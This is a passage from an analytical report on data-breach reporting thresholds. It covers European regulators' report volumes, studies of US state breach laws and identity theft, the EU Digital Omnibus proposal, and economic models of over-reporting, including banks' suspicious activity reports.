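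The gap persisted in 2025. Spain's regulator received 2,765 reports that year, according to apd.cat's *2,765 data breaches reported in Spain in 2025* (2026), while the Dutch regulator received fourteen times as many from a much smaller population. Spanish organisations seem to report serious breaches, since they sent more than 200 million messages to people affected by high-risk breaches that year, or about four for every person in the country. They may not report minor ones, such as misdirected letters, to the regulator.

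Bisogni found that reports in Ireland rose by about 102% from the year before the GDPR to the year after. He compared this with his much smaller estimates for American laws and concluded that the GDPR had a far stronger effect. The comparison is weak because it relies on one country, part of the 2019 figure is extrapolated from the first five months, and it does not account for growth that was already under way.

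He also pointed out that the Netherlands recorded more than sixteen times as many breaches in 2018 as the whole United States, 20,881 against 1,244. But the Dutch figure counts reports that a regulator received, most of which the public never saw, while the American figure counts breaches that became publicly known. Many American breaches are reported only to the affected customers and perhaps a state official who does not publish them. The United States very likely has fewer reports for its size, since its laws cover fewer kinds of data and most include a test of harm, but these two figures can't be used to measure the difference.

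### Comparing American states

Bisogni's work on the United States is better suited to isolating the effect of a law's wording, because state laws differ at the same moment, while national news, new kinds of attack and the growth of computing affect all the states. He and his co-authors used 1,502 breaches from 2014 and 2015 that the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, had collected from officials and the press. They estimated how the number of breaches in each state and sector varied with the provisions of the state's law, adjusting for the number of organisations there.

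| Provision | Estimated effect on publicly known breaches | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-of-harm exemption | −21% | −35% to −3% |
| Attorney general receives notices and publishes them | +43% | +7% to +93% |
| Attorney general receives notices but does not publish them | +5% | −14% to +28% |
| Company must also tell credit agencies | +34% | +11% to +61% |
| Cap on penalties | −5% | −20% to +12% |
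| Customers can sue over a failure to notify | +13% | −6% to +35% |

Only the first row is about the trigger. It suggests that a risk-of-harm exemption reduces the number of breaches that come to light by roughly a fifth, though the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to a third. If companies use the exemption only for harmless losses, precision rises and recall stays the same, but if they use it for embarrassing ones, recall falls. We can't tell from the estimate which is happening, and other evidence is hard to find because most states don't require companies to record their decisions.

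Publication raises the count partly because the data include only breaches that became public. An attorney general who posts notices on a website therefore adds to the count even if companies behave exactly as before. The row for attorneys general who receive notices without publishing them shows no clear effect, which supports this explanation. Bisogni does not know how credit agencies raise the count, but he suggests that they may pass the news on or send consumers a second warning.

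He found no clear effect of penalties and inferred that companies worry more about their reputation than about fines. But the intervals are wide enough to include a moderate effect, and a cap on penalties is a poor indicator of how often companies pay them. The result also does not rule out an effect of the GDPR's much larger fines in Europe.

The rate of known breaches varied far more between sectors than between laws. Education had twelve times as many known breaches per organisation as retail and other business, and medicine had nine times as many. An unusually large share of the retail breaches came from hacking and an unusually small share from accidental disclosure, which suggests that shops fail to notice or report their own mistakes.

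The method assigns each breach to the state where the company has its headquarters, but the duty to notify depends on where the victims live. A company with customers in many states may follow the strictest law everywhere, which would make the laws look less different than they are. The method also assumes that organisations in the same sector suffer breaches at the same rate in every state. When Bisogni left out finance and general business, where most of the multi-state companies are, the direction of the estimates did not change.

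A second analysis covered 8,171 breaches in all fifty states from 2005 to 2017, when most states passed their first law. Comparing states before and after they passed a law with states that had not changed theirs gave an estimate too imprecise to be useful, ranging from about a third fewer known breaches to about half more. Bisogni then used a statistical model that allows states and years to differ but assumes the differences are not extreme. This gave an increase of 11%, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 23% rise. The effect of attorneys general publishing notices was again clearer, at 28%.

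In the same model, known breaches rose by 14% a year even after allowing for changes in the law. At that rate, the count nearly doubles in five years, so comparing the number of reports before a reform with the number several years later will show a large increase whether or not the reform had any effect.

Of these comparisons, the estimate for the risk-of-harm exemption best isolates the effect of wording, and its direction and rough size are trustworthy. The Dutch change of 2018 is the next best test. It is good evidence that a lower threshold brings in more reports, particularly of small mistakes, but not of how many more. The differences between European countries mainly show how much reporting varies even when the wording is the same. Penalties, publicity and regulators' habits can evidently matter more than the text of the trigger.

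### How many of the reports were needless?

Regulators act on very few of the reports they receive. Of about 5,500 reports in 2016, the Dutch regulator gave more than 4,000 a first look, reprimanded about a hundred organisations and opened a few dozen deeper inquiries, according to Security Management's *2016 bijna 5500 datalekken*. The regulator had imposed no fines by May 2017. Spain's regulator referred 11 of its 2,765 cases for investigation in 2025, or 0.4%.

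These percentages do not measure precision, because a formal investigation may find nothing and a report can be useful without leading to one. In its review of 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a report from an IT supplier hit by ransomware. An inspector phoned the supplier, asked for the forensic findings and discovered that it had judged the extent of the theft by what the attackers claimed to have taken. Some of its customers wrongly believed that their data was safe. The supplier had to correct this, and more victims received a warning as a result. The regulator also uses reports to spot trends, such as a run of attacks on hotels and travel companies.

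Duplicate reports are a clearer source of waste. Security Management's *Veel meer datalekken door cyberaanvallen gemeld* reported that breaches at 28 IT suppliers produced 1,800 of the nearly 25,000 reports the Dutch regulator received in one year. That averages 64 reports per supplier, because every affected customer had its own duty to report. The breaches were serious, with an estimated seven million victims or more, so a higher threshold would not have removed the duplicates, but letting each supplier file one report for all its customers might have.

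Bisogni thinks European organisations over-inform their regulators because the reports stay private and do little damage to a company's reputation. He also thinks the extra reports burden everyone without a clear gain in security. Misdirected letters dominate the Dutch figures, which fits his view, but the high volume alone does not prove it. The GDPR requires organisations to report many small mistakes, so an organisation can comply with the law and still send a report of little use.

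Over-reporting and under-reporting can also occur together. The Netherlands had the highest reporting rate in Bisogni's comparison, but its regulator still has to look for unreported breaches. In 2025 the regulator received 1,376 tips about data breaches from the public. Its inspectors use these tips and press stories to check whether the organisations concerned have reported the breaches.

### The European Union's plan to raise the threshold

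On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Organisations would have to report a breach to the regulator only if it was "likely to result in a high risk" to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72, according to LexBlog (2025). The European Data Protection Board would prepare a common reporting form. The stated purpose is to focus on higher-risk incidents, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*.

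The regulators who receive the reports agree with the change. In a joint opinion in February 2026, the Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline, though they opposed other parts of the package, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. This is probably the best evidence that the present trigger is too broad for regulators, although they also have an interest in a lighter workload.

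The change is not yet law. Member states were still commenting on a compromise text in March 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026), and Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* describes the 72-hour rule as still in force.

A lawyer at White & Case (2026) argues that the extra day would make very little difference to most companies, because a first report has to be sketchy anyway and the details follow later. The new threshold would matter more. It already determines when an organisation must warn the people affected, so regulators would lose most of the reports about breaches too minor to require such a warning. These include many reports of misdirected letters, which the reform is meant to reduce. But the proposal would also reverse the default for cases that nobody can yet assess. A company that loses an unencrypted laptop and doesn't know who has it must currently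 report the loss, because it cannot say that a risk is unlikely. Under the proposal, it would not have to report the loss until it had reason to think that a high risk was likely.

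## Did broader reporting duties reduce harm or raise investment in security?

A wider trigger creates more work for everyone who writes or reads the reports, so it should bring some benefit. Breach laws could reduce harm in two ways. People who receive a notice can freeze their credit or watch their accounts, and companies that want to avoid sending one can improve their security beforehand. Researchers have mostly studied the effect on identity theft, using complaints that victims send to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They know much less about how the laws affected companies' security.

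### Kesari's comparison of state laws

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) comes closest to testing the wording of a trigger, because it estimates the effects of particular provisions as well as the effect of having a breach law. It uses annual identity theft reports per 100,000 people in each state from 2000 to 2020.

The simplest way to estimate a law's effect is to compare a state that passed it with one that did not. In an example from Kesari, Colorado's rate fell from 92.5 to 89 reports per 100,000 people when it adopted a breach law, while the rate in New Mexico, which had no law, rose from 83 to 87.5. Colorado's drop of 3.5 and New Mexico's rise of 4.5 suggest that the law prevented 8 reports per 100,000 people. But this estimate is right only if both rates would have changed by the same amount without the law, and rates in different states often change by different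 amounts.

Kesari's method, synthetic control, replaces New Mexico with a blend of several states. Suppose a state had 80 reports per 100,000 people two years before it passed a provision and 90 the year before. Over the same period, one state without the provision went from 70 to 78, and another went from 100 to 114. Neither is a good match, but a blend of two-thirds of the first and one-third of the second gives exactly 80 and 90. If those two states have 84 and 120 the following year, the blend predicts 96 for the state that passed the provision. If that state has 90, the provision appears to have cut reports by 6, or about 6%.

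A program searches for the best weights across many states and years. Kesari also gave it figures on internet access, age, race, education and credit card use. The "staggered" version of the method accounts for states adopting each provision at different times. It makes a blend for every adopting state, lines the results up by years since adoption, and averages them. The weights are a compromise between fitting each state well and fitting well on average. If a blend did not track a state before the law, a gap between them afterwards is very weak evidence that the law had an effect.

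The table gives Kesari's estimates. In the last two columns, zero would mean that the blends matched the real states perfectly before the law.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports per 100,000 people | Change in % | Mismatch before the law, on average | Mismatch before the law, state by state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach notification law | −4.50 | −5.55% | 0.113 | 0.337 |
| Company must notify a state regulator | −10.67 | −9.58% | 0.073 | 0.420 |
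| Company must notify credit agencies | −10.43 | −7.71% | 0.021 | 0.562 |
| Fixed time limit for notices | −7.88 | −9.32% | 0.459 | 0.448 |
| Victims can sue | −3.66 | −3.40% | 0.026 | 0.250 |
| Encrypted data counts if the key is also taken | −15.65 | −11.46% | 0.030 | 0.247 |
| No risk-of-harm exemption | +5.15 | +4.91% | 0.011 | 0.060 |

The method does not produce ordinary margins of error, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller effects differ from zero. As a check, Kesari ran 500 simulations that assigned a law to random states at random times. The real estimate was near the extreme end of the simulated estimates, which suggests it was more than noise, but he does not report this check for every provision.

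### Does removing the harm exemption increase identity theft?

The last row is the most relevant to the choice of trigger, and the most surprising. Removing a risk-of-harm exemption broadens the trigger. One would expect this to reduce identity theft slightly or do nothing, but Kesari estimates that it raised reports by nearly 5%. (He puts the cost at $345 million, which looks like a slip. The formula behind his other figures gives about $117 million for 5.15 extra reports per 100,000 people.)

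The blends for this estimate fit better before the law than those for any other provision, which is a reason to trust the estimate. But Kesari notes that the fit was weaker in the last period before the laws took effect. If the states and their blends were already drifting apart by then, part of the apparent effect may be a trend that began earlier.

The estimate also relies on very few states. Kesari lists eight jurisdictions without the exemption. He excluded California because it had too little data from before its law, and the District of Columbia's provision dates only from June 2020. That leaves Georgia, Illinois, Minnesota, New York, Tennessee and Texas. Four of these six adopted the provision in 2005, so he had at most five years of earlier data to build their blends. The results also varied, and reports fell in some states.

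Researchers disagree about which states have the broader trigger. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) lists 21 laws with no exemption for harmless breaches, while Kesari counts eight and Hayes nine. If Vaaler and Greenwood are right, many of the states Kesari used for comparison had the same trigger as the states he was testing.

People may also have complained more without suffering more theft. Someone who gets a letter about a breach may check their accounts, find an old fraud and report it. The FTC received about 249,000 identity theft reports in 2005, while a survey carried out for it suggested that 8.3 million people had been victims that year (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2008, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*). Only about 3% of victims seem to have complained. If extra letters raised that share to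 3.15%, reports would rise by 5% without any additional theft.

Kesari considered this explanation and sees no strong evidence that notices make people complain more. Reports fell on average when states passed their first breach laws and letters began to arrive where few had before. This argument is reasonable, but a first law also produces letters about serious breaches, which may prevent enough theft to outweigh the extra complaints. Removing an exemption mainly adds letters about breaches that companies consider harmless. These letters can prevent little theft but can still worry people.

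One finding also counts weakly against his reply. Romanosky and colleagues found in 2008 that reports were higher by about 1.2 per 100,000 people (4%) six months after a law took effect, and that the increase had gone by the next half-year. A burst of complaints after the first letters would produce this pattern. However, the researchers estimated many such figures, and one of them could easily be a fluke.

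Kesari's explanation is that exemptions encourage precautions. To use one, a company usually has to investigate the breach, and the records and staff this requires may also help prevent breaches. A company may also limit the harm a breach could do to avoid an embarrassing notice. It loses that incentive if it must give notice whatever the risk. This explanation is plausible and fits the earlier argument that triggers should depend on precautions rather than luck. But Kesari measured complaints, not precautions, so he cannot show that companies behaved this way.

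Two other studies tested the same question and got different answers. Sullivan and Maniff (2016), whose work Kesari summarises, found that risk-of-harm exemptions were associated with more identity theft. They used data up to 2015 and looked for provisions common in states with good or bad records. Their finding is only a correlation, since states with growing identity theft may pass different laws. Kesari attributes the disagreement to his longer study period and different method.

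The 2008 study by Romanosky and colleagues compared seven states with strict laws to the other states with laws. They called a law strict if it required notice whenever someone had acquired the data and applied to both businesses and government agencies. Strict laws did no better, with a difference of less than 0.1 reports per 100,000 people. The margin of error was about 2 reports, or 7% of the average rate, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. The data also ended in 2006, when most of the laws were less than two years old.

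The evidence gives no good reason to expect a broader trigger to reduce identity theft, but it is too weak to show that a broader trigger increases it.

### Encrypted data and time limits

The largest effect in Kesari's table comes from closing the gap that excused companies from giving notice when a thief took encrypted data and its key. Reports fell by 11.46% on average, and fell in most of the states that made this change. The change also broadens the trigger, but it adds notices only from companies that failed to keep their keys safe. According to Kesari, the California legislators who closed the gap expected it to work mainly by getting organisations to use encryption rather than by producing more notices.

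The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is hard to believe, because breaches cause only part of identity theft. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) cites a survey in which 11% of the victims who knew how the thief got their data blamed a breach. If that share is right, closing the gap would have had to prevent every theft caused by a breach, and some others. A 2006 survey attributed 35% of identity fraud to information that businesses controlled. Even at that share, closing the gap would have had to prevent a third of those cases, although it affects only breaches in which the key was also lost.

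The same problem applies to the other large effects in the table, though less so to the duty to notify credit agencies. If that duty leads people to freeze their credit, the freeze also protects them from thieves who got their data elsewhere, such as from a stolen wallet. Closing the encryption gap has no obvious benefit of this kind. Sullivan and Maniff also found that encryption rules were associated with more identity theft, so the two studies disagree here as well.

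Fixed time limits have the least certain benefit of the provisions that seem to help. Kesari compared states that set any limit, mostly 45, 60 or 90 days, with states that only required notice without unreasonable delay. He found 9.32% fewer reports in the states with a limit, but the blends of comparison states matched them poorly before the law, even on average. The mismatch was four times as large as for the provision with the next worst match.

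The effect of a time limit is also hard to separate from the effects of other duties. According to his appendix, only seven states had a time limit before 2018. Six of them introduced it on the same day as a duty to notify a regulator, credit agencies or both, and Ohio and Wisconsin did so in their first breach laws. Only Tennessee introduced a limit separately, in 2016. In the other six states, the time limit may have done nothing while the other duties reduced identity theft.

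Faster notice could still reduce harm in a way that these studies miss. Victims lose less money the sooner they discover a fraud, according to surveys cited by Romanosky and colleagues. A faster notice might therefore halve someone's loss without changing the FTC's count of identity thefts.

### Do breach laws reduce identity theft at all?

Several studies estimate that notification laws reduce identity theft by between zero and about 6%. If the laws as a whole have little effect, small changes to their triggers are unlikely to have much either.

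In 2008 Romanosky and colleagues found no clear effect of breach notification laws on identity theft. They compared each state before and after its law with states that had no law at the time, and adjusted for income, unemployment, population and other differences. Their estimate was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 4% either way. They gave several reasons they might have missed a real effect, including that breaches may cause too small a share of identity theft for a change to be detectable and that companies might not yet have had time to change.

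With three more years of data, up to 2009, the same three researchers did find an effect. They estimated a reduction of 5.7% in their manuscript and 6.1% in the version a journal published in 2011. They describe this as a fall in identity theft "caused by data breaches", although the FTC data they used covers every cause. Kesari reads it as a fall in all reports. If it refers only to thefts caused by breaches, total identity theft would have fallen by around 1% or 2%.

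Bisogni and Asghari studied 3.9 million reports from 2005 to 2017. They thought the usual before-and-after comparison was unreliable, partly because trends already differed between states before the laws passed, so they used the same kind of statistical model as in Bisogni's work on breach counts. They estimated that a breach law reduced reports by 2.5%, give or take 3%, so the true effect could be zero.

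Vaaler and Greenwood also found a reduction from 2005 to 2010, but none over the whole period from 2005 to 2019.

| Study | Period | Estimated effect of a breach law on identity theft reports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues, 2008 | 2002–2006 | None found | Most laws were very new |
| Romanosky and colleagues, 2011 | 2002–2009 | −6.1% | Ends before the last states passed laws |
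| Bisogni and Asghari | 2005–2017 | −2.5% (±3%) | Starts two years after California's law |
| Vaaler and Greenwood | 2005–2019 | A fall up to 2010, none overall | Method can mislead when states adopt laws at different times |
| Kesari | 2000–2020 | −5.55% | Effects varied widely between states |

The weakness listed in Vaaler and Greenwood's row comes from their method, two-way fixed effects, which can compare states that have just passed a law with states that already had one. Kesari, defending his own approach, explains that if the earlier laws are still taking effect, the comparison group is changing too, and the estimate can even have the wrong sign.

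The effect may seem to fade because national companies adopted one policy for the whole country after the first few laws, since the duty to notify depends on where the victims live. Bisogni and Asghari calculate that states with breach laws contained about a third of US firms in 2005 and 84% by 2008. If so, a state that passed its law in 2014 would have changed little, because its residents were already receiving notices from large companies.

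This also means that all five studies could underestimate the benefit of having breach laws. If California's 2003 law improved security at national companies, people in every state gained, including the comparison states, so comparing states would miss that shared benefit. California's own experience is little help, because Kesari had to leave out the 2003 law and two of the other studies have no data from before it took effect.

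Many people do not act on the notices they receive, which would explain a small effect. In a survey cited by Romanosky and colleagues, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach notification letters. After the ChoicePoint breach, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring, according to a company vice president. Kesari puts the uptake of such offers at 9% to 30% and suggests enrolling people automatically.

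These results best fit a modest reduction in identity theft from breach laws as a whole, perhaps a few per cent. That reading is also consistent with no reduction in the later years.

### Did companies become more secure?

Vaaler and Greenwood looked at breaches themselves as well as identity theft. They used breach reports from 2005 to 2019, collected by the non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, to compare states before and after their laws took effect. They found no significant change in the number of breaches or records exposed. This held for every type of law they tested, including those that allow victims to sue. They concluded that the laws had failed to make companies more secure.

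Romanosky and colleagues had already warned against drawing conclusions from such counts. The data include only disclosed breaches, and the laws exist to make companies disclose them. Suppose companies in a state suffer 100 breaches a year and disclose 40. After a breach law, better security reduces the total to 80, but companies now disclose half. The count is still 40, although breaches have fallen by a fifth. Vaaler and Greenwood describe their results as precise, but a rise in disclosure can hide a fall in breaches even when the estimate is precise.

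The same problem arises with oil spills. A study cited by Romanosky and colleagues found that when the US Coast Guard increased its monitoring of oil transfers by 10%, the volume of oil spilled fell by 3.1%, but the number of recorded spills rose by 2.1%. The number of spills alone would have suggested that monitoring made things worse. Volume depends less on detection, but breaches have no equally good measure, since the count of exposed records also depends on disclosure.

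The usual theory is that customers will abandon a company that discloses a breach, so companies will invest in security to keep them. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested whether customers left Home Depot, an American home improvement chain, after a breach became public. In September 2014 a journalist revealed that hackers had stolen payment card details from the chain, which later put the number of cards at 56 million.

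The breach affected the whole chain, so no unaffected Home Depot stores were available for comparison. Hydari and colleagues instead compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's, the chain's main competitor, within three miles and 114 stores that did not. Angry customers could more easily switch to Lowe's if one was nearby, so sales should have fallen more in the first group. Over the 11 weeks from the disclosure, the researchers found no difference in sales between the two groups, and the result held when they set the distance at one mile or six. They inferred that breach disclosure laws may be ineffective because their main mechanism does not work.

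That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The data covered only debit card payments that went through one bank, and the margin of error for sales was wide enough to include a fall of about 16% at the stores with competition. The estimates for visits are more precise and make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss customers who stayed away from both groups of stores, for instance by putting off a new kitchen. One chain may also not be typical. In another study that Hydari and colleagues cite, a retailer's customers spent less through the breached sales channel, although many switched to the retailer's other channel and the effect faded.

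A breach can be expensive even if a company loses few sales. ChoicePoint paid about $26 million in fines, settlements and fees after its breach, according to Romanosky and colleagues, and the retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million after a breach it disclosed in 2007. Share prices react only mildly. One study that Romanosky and colleagues cite found an average fall of 0.6% on the day of disclosure, which did not last. So companies have some financial reason to prevent breaches, even though customers and investors probably don't punish them for long.

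The most direct evidence that reporting duties raised investment is still the interviews with security chiefs that Schneier quoted. Romanosky and colleagues apparently cite the same study when they write that firms seem to have made significant improvements despite the small effect on share prices. Interviews can show how a law might work inside a company, but they can't show how much that company would have spent without the law. Attacks were growing at the time, and every company had other reasons to spend more.

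More spending on security does not always reduce breaches. Hydari and colleagues describe a study in which investment in security reduced breaches at organisations that relied less on digital systems but increased them at highly digital ones, perhaps because skilled hackers used the spending as a clue to which targets were valuable. They also mention a study in which firms improved their security after researchers told them about their weaknesses. This suggests that learning from an incident, or from someone else's report of one, could matter as much as a company's fear of bad publicity.

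None of this evidence shows that a broader trigger leads to more security, so the argument that it will make organisations invest more rests on theory. Vaaler and Greenwood found no effect on breaches from any type of law they tested, but their measure could have missed one. The interviews covered the duty to notify in general, not the threshold for it.

### Who receives the report

The evidence for a duty to notify a state regulator is stronger than the evidence for any feature of the trigger itself. Kesari found that this duty reduced identity theft reports by 9.58%. Sullivan and Maniff disagree with him about exemptions, encryption and time limits, but they also found less identity theft in states with the duty. About half the states had adopted it before 2018. Several, including Montana, Oregon and Washington, added it nine or ten years after their first breach law, so its effect is easier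 to separate from that of the law as a whole than the effect of a time limit is.

The true effect is probably smaller than 9.58%. Arizona probably should not have been in the average. Its estimated reduction was more than 100 reports per 100,000 people, about ten times the average, but Kesari lists its duty as dating only from August 2018, and he says he left out states that adopted one after 2017 because too little data followed. The overall estimate fell to 8.42% when he removed the states with extreme results, and to 5.97% when he removed those whose blends fitted badly. Even a 5.97% reduction is large if breaches cause only a tenth of identity theft.

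The duty to notify credit agencies had a similar effect, at 7.71%, and removing the extreme results made little difference. The blends for this duty fitted individual states worse than those for any other provision, but Sullivan and Maniff again found an effect in the same direction. Both duties send the report to someone with more expertise than the average customer, who may throw the letter away.

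Publishing breach notices does not seem to have the same benefit. More breaches become known when attorneys general publish the notices they receive, but Bisogni and Asghari found no clear change in identity theft. They see this as good news because it suggests that companies were already warning their customers, whether or not the public would find out. It is also a reason to doubt that publicizing more breaches reduces harm. The finding does not contradict Kesari's, because he tested whether a regulator receives the notices, not whether it publishes them.

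Kesari cannot tell why notifying a regulator helps. Companies may take more care if a breach could lead to an investigation. In 2018, for example, Uber reached a $148 million settlement with a group of attorneys general over a breach. Regulators may also be better at reaching the people affected and getting them to act. Credit agencies can freeze a customer's credit report or watch for suspicious applications.

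If the benefit comes from investigations, it depends on the regulator's staff as well as on the law. Kesari cites figures showing that California's attorney general had a budget of $5 million and 23 lawyers for consumer protection. Attorneys general have concentrated on high-profile breaches and on cases where several states can share the work. An office of that size would rarely investigate the minor breaches that a broader trigger adds, but it would still have to sort through them to find the serious ones.

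## Why do organisations report too much or too little?

A law can make an event reportable, but the organisation responsible usually decides whether the regulator hears of it. In economists' models of this decision, an organisation reports an event if the penalty for staying silent, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is greater than the cost of reporting. That cost includes staff time and legal fees, as well as lawsuits and lost business if the news gets out.

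### A trivial event and a grave one

Suppose one of an operator's agents sends junk through a shop's contact form, and another steals passwords from a hospital. Reporting the junk message would cost €2,000 in staff time, and reporting the theft would cost €2 million in lawsuits and lost contracts. The penalty for failing to report an event is €10 million, and the regulator has a 5% chance of discovering an unreported one.

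A clear law might require a report whenever an agent breaks into someone else's computer. Using a contact form is not a break-in, so the operator has no reason to report the junk message. It must report the theft, but the expected penalty for staying silent is €500,000 (a 5% chance of paying €10 million), far less than the €2 million that reporting would cost. An operator that cares only about money would therefore report neither incident.

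A vague law might require a report of any "significant" event. The theft is obviously significant, but the calculation is the same as before, so the operator still does not report it. The operator is less sure about the junk message. If it sees a 10% chance that the regulator would call the message significant, the expected penalty for not reporting it is 10% of €500,000, or €50,000. That is 25 times the cost of a report, so the operator reports the message even though the regulator does not need to know about it.

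The last two rows of the table add audits that raise the chance of discovery to 25%.

| Law | Expected penalty for hiding the junk message | Report (€2,000)? | Expected penalty for hiding the theft | Report (€2 million)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, no audits | €0 | No | €500,000 | No |
| Vague, no audits | €50,000 | Yes | €500,000 | No |
| Clear, with audits | €0 | No | €2.5 million | Yes |
| Vague, with audits | €250,000 | Yes | €2.5 million | Yes |

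Organisations also obey laws out of habit or principle, so these calculations show only the direction in which incentives push them. The calculations fit the Dutch breach reports, in which misdirected letters dominate. Reporting such a mistake has few consequences, while reporting a serious hack can lead to fines and claims. But misdirected letters may dominate simply because they are far more common than hacks.

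### Audits and honest ignorance

Laube and Böhme (2015) built a fuller model of this decision in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, with a regulator and two identical firms. They measure all costs in multiples of the direct cost of a breach, such as the cost of cleaning up infected machines.

1. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security. A firm that spends nothing will certainly suffer a breach. One that spends half the cost of a breach has a 22% chance of a breach starting in its own systems.
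2. A breach at one firm can spread to the other.
3. A firm notices 80% of its breaches, which is about what the best detection software managed in a 1999 evaluation.
4. The firm decides whether to report a breach it has noticed. Reporting brings a disclosure cost, D, from paperwork and bad publicity. The regulator uses the report to advise the other firm, which makes breaches less likely to spread.
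5. The regulator audits firms that have reported nothing, with probability a. An audit always finds a breach if there was one, and the firm then pays the disclosure cost plus a sanction, S.

A firm that reports pays D, and a firm that stays silent expects to pay a × (D + S). It therefore reports only if a is at least D / (D + S). This threshold differs slightly from the simple rule above because a firm that gets caught still pays the disclosure cost.

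In Laube and Böhme's model of two firms, neither reports a breach without audits, however large the sanction, because the advice that follows from a report helps only the other firm. If the disclosure cost and the sanction both equal the direct cost of the breach, the regulator must audit half of all firms to get them to report. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so Laube and Böhme calculate that a law covering all of them would require more than 40,000 audits. Raising the sanction to nine times the direct cost of the breach would reduce the share to a tenth, or about 8,000 audits.

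Heavier sanctions create another problem, because an audit cannot show whether a firm hid a breach or never noticed it. In the model, the regulator punishes both equally. This does not affect what a firm does about a breach it knows of, but a firm that reports everything it finds can still be punished for what it missed. With half of firms audited and the lower sanction, an honest firm that missed a breach has a 50% chance of paying 2. With a tenth audited and the higher sanction, it has a 10% chance of paying 10. The average penalty is the same, but in the second case a few blameless firms pay ten times what the breach cost them. To avoid this, a regulator has to keep sanctions moderate and pay for more audits. If sanctions are too heavy and audits too frequent, firms spend more on security than the breaches justify.

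Laube and Böhme conclude that mandatory reporting lowers total costs only when breaches spread easily, reporting is cheap, firms notice most of their breaches and the regulator gives useful advice. They add that nobody had good evidence on whether regulators' advice was useful. Kesari later found an encouraging result for laws that require firms to notify a state regulator, but it does not show that the regulator's advice was the reason.

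The model probably makes reporting laws look worse than they are. It leaves out losses to customers, whom many of these laws exist to protect. It also assumes that only an audit can expose a firm that stays silent, but victims, journalists and employees do so too. And it predicts that firms report nothing without audits, yet the Dutch regulator still receives many reports although it investigates few of them. The model is more convincing for breaches that are embarrassing and hard for outsiders to discover.

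### How higher fines can produce less information

Banks offer the best-documented case of over-reporting. In the United States, they must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, when a transaction looks like money laundering. Regulators left "suspicious" vague so that criminals could not plan around it. They fine banks for failing to report, but not for false alarms. In *Remarks of William J. Fox*, FinCEN's then director used "defensive filing" to mean reporting transactions that are not really suspicious.

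*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how this can defeat the purpose of reporting. In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transfer and learn whether it looks suspicious, and then decides whether to report it. The authorities see only whether the bank reported, not how suspicious it was, and choose how hard to investigate. They fine the bank if they uncover laundering that it did not report.

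For example, suppose 100 of a bank's 1,000 transfers are money laundering. Monitoring costs $50 per transfer and flags 80 of the 100 laundering transfers, but also 180 of the 900 legal ones. Each report costs the bank $100, and the authorities uncover one in ten cases of unreported laundering. The bank's best policy depends on the fine for unreported laundering.

| Fine per missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Share of reports that are laundering |
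|---|---|---|---|
| Below $9,500 | Does not monitor | 0 | None |
| $9,500 to $37,000 | Reports only flagged transfers | 260 | 31% |
| Above $37,000 | Reports every transfer | 1,000 | 10% |

Even a transfer that looks innocent has a 2.7% chance of being laundering, because 20 of the 740 unflagged transfers are. The bank therefore has a 0.27% chance of a fine if it doesn't report one. Once the fine passes $37,000, the expected fine exceeds the $100 cost of a report, so the bank reports every transfer. Recall is then perfect, but the authorities know no more than if the bank had reported nothing, because 10% of the reported transfers are laundering, the same share as among all transfers. As fines rise, successful prosecutions increase and then fall back to where they started. Takáts calls this the "information Laffer curve", after the idea that very high tax rates can bring in less revenue.

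If monitoring cost $300 per transfer, no fine would work. The bank would monitor only if the fine exceeded $40,750, but a fine that large would also make it report everything. Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report. In this example, a $20 fee would solve the problem for fines between $41,400 and $44,400. He also argues that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the authorities investigate serious crimes harder, which already raises a bank's risk of a fine.

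The historical evidence for the model is suggestive. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, while fines rose steeply. Federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But these are only a few annual figures from one country, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, such as a change of priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

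*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found a better result from stricter enforcement in Italy. It compared inspected banks' reports, before and after on-site inspections, with those of other banks. Inspections increased the number of reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. In Takáts's model, pressure is harmful only when there is too much of it, and Italian banks may have been on the rising part of his curve.

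### Are American banks reporting too much?

American banks and other financial businesses now file far more reports than when Takáts wrote. They filed fewer than 700,000 in 2004. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the total rose from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 to 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, when the agency imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties. John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible for the system, said in *Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley* (2025) that regulatory pressure had led to more and more reports that were "not so useful".

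However, the reports evidently have some value. According to FinCEN, about 10% of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025 began with a suspicious activity report. In nearly 89% of the cases they opened, the main suspect appeared in at least one bank filing of some kind. In a survey of about 1,400 people who search the data, 91% found it valuable, though FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the survey less useful.

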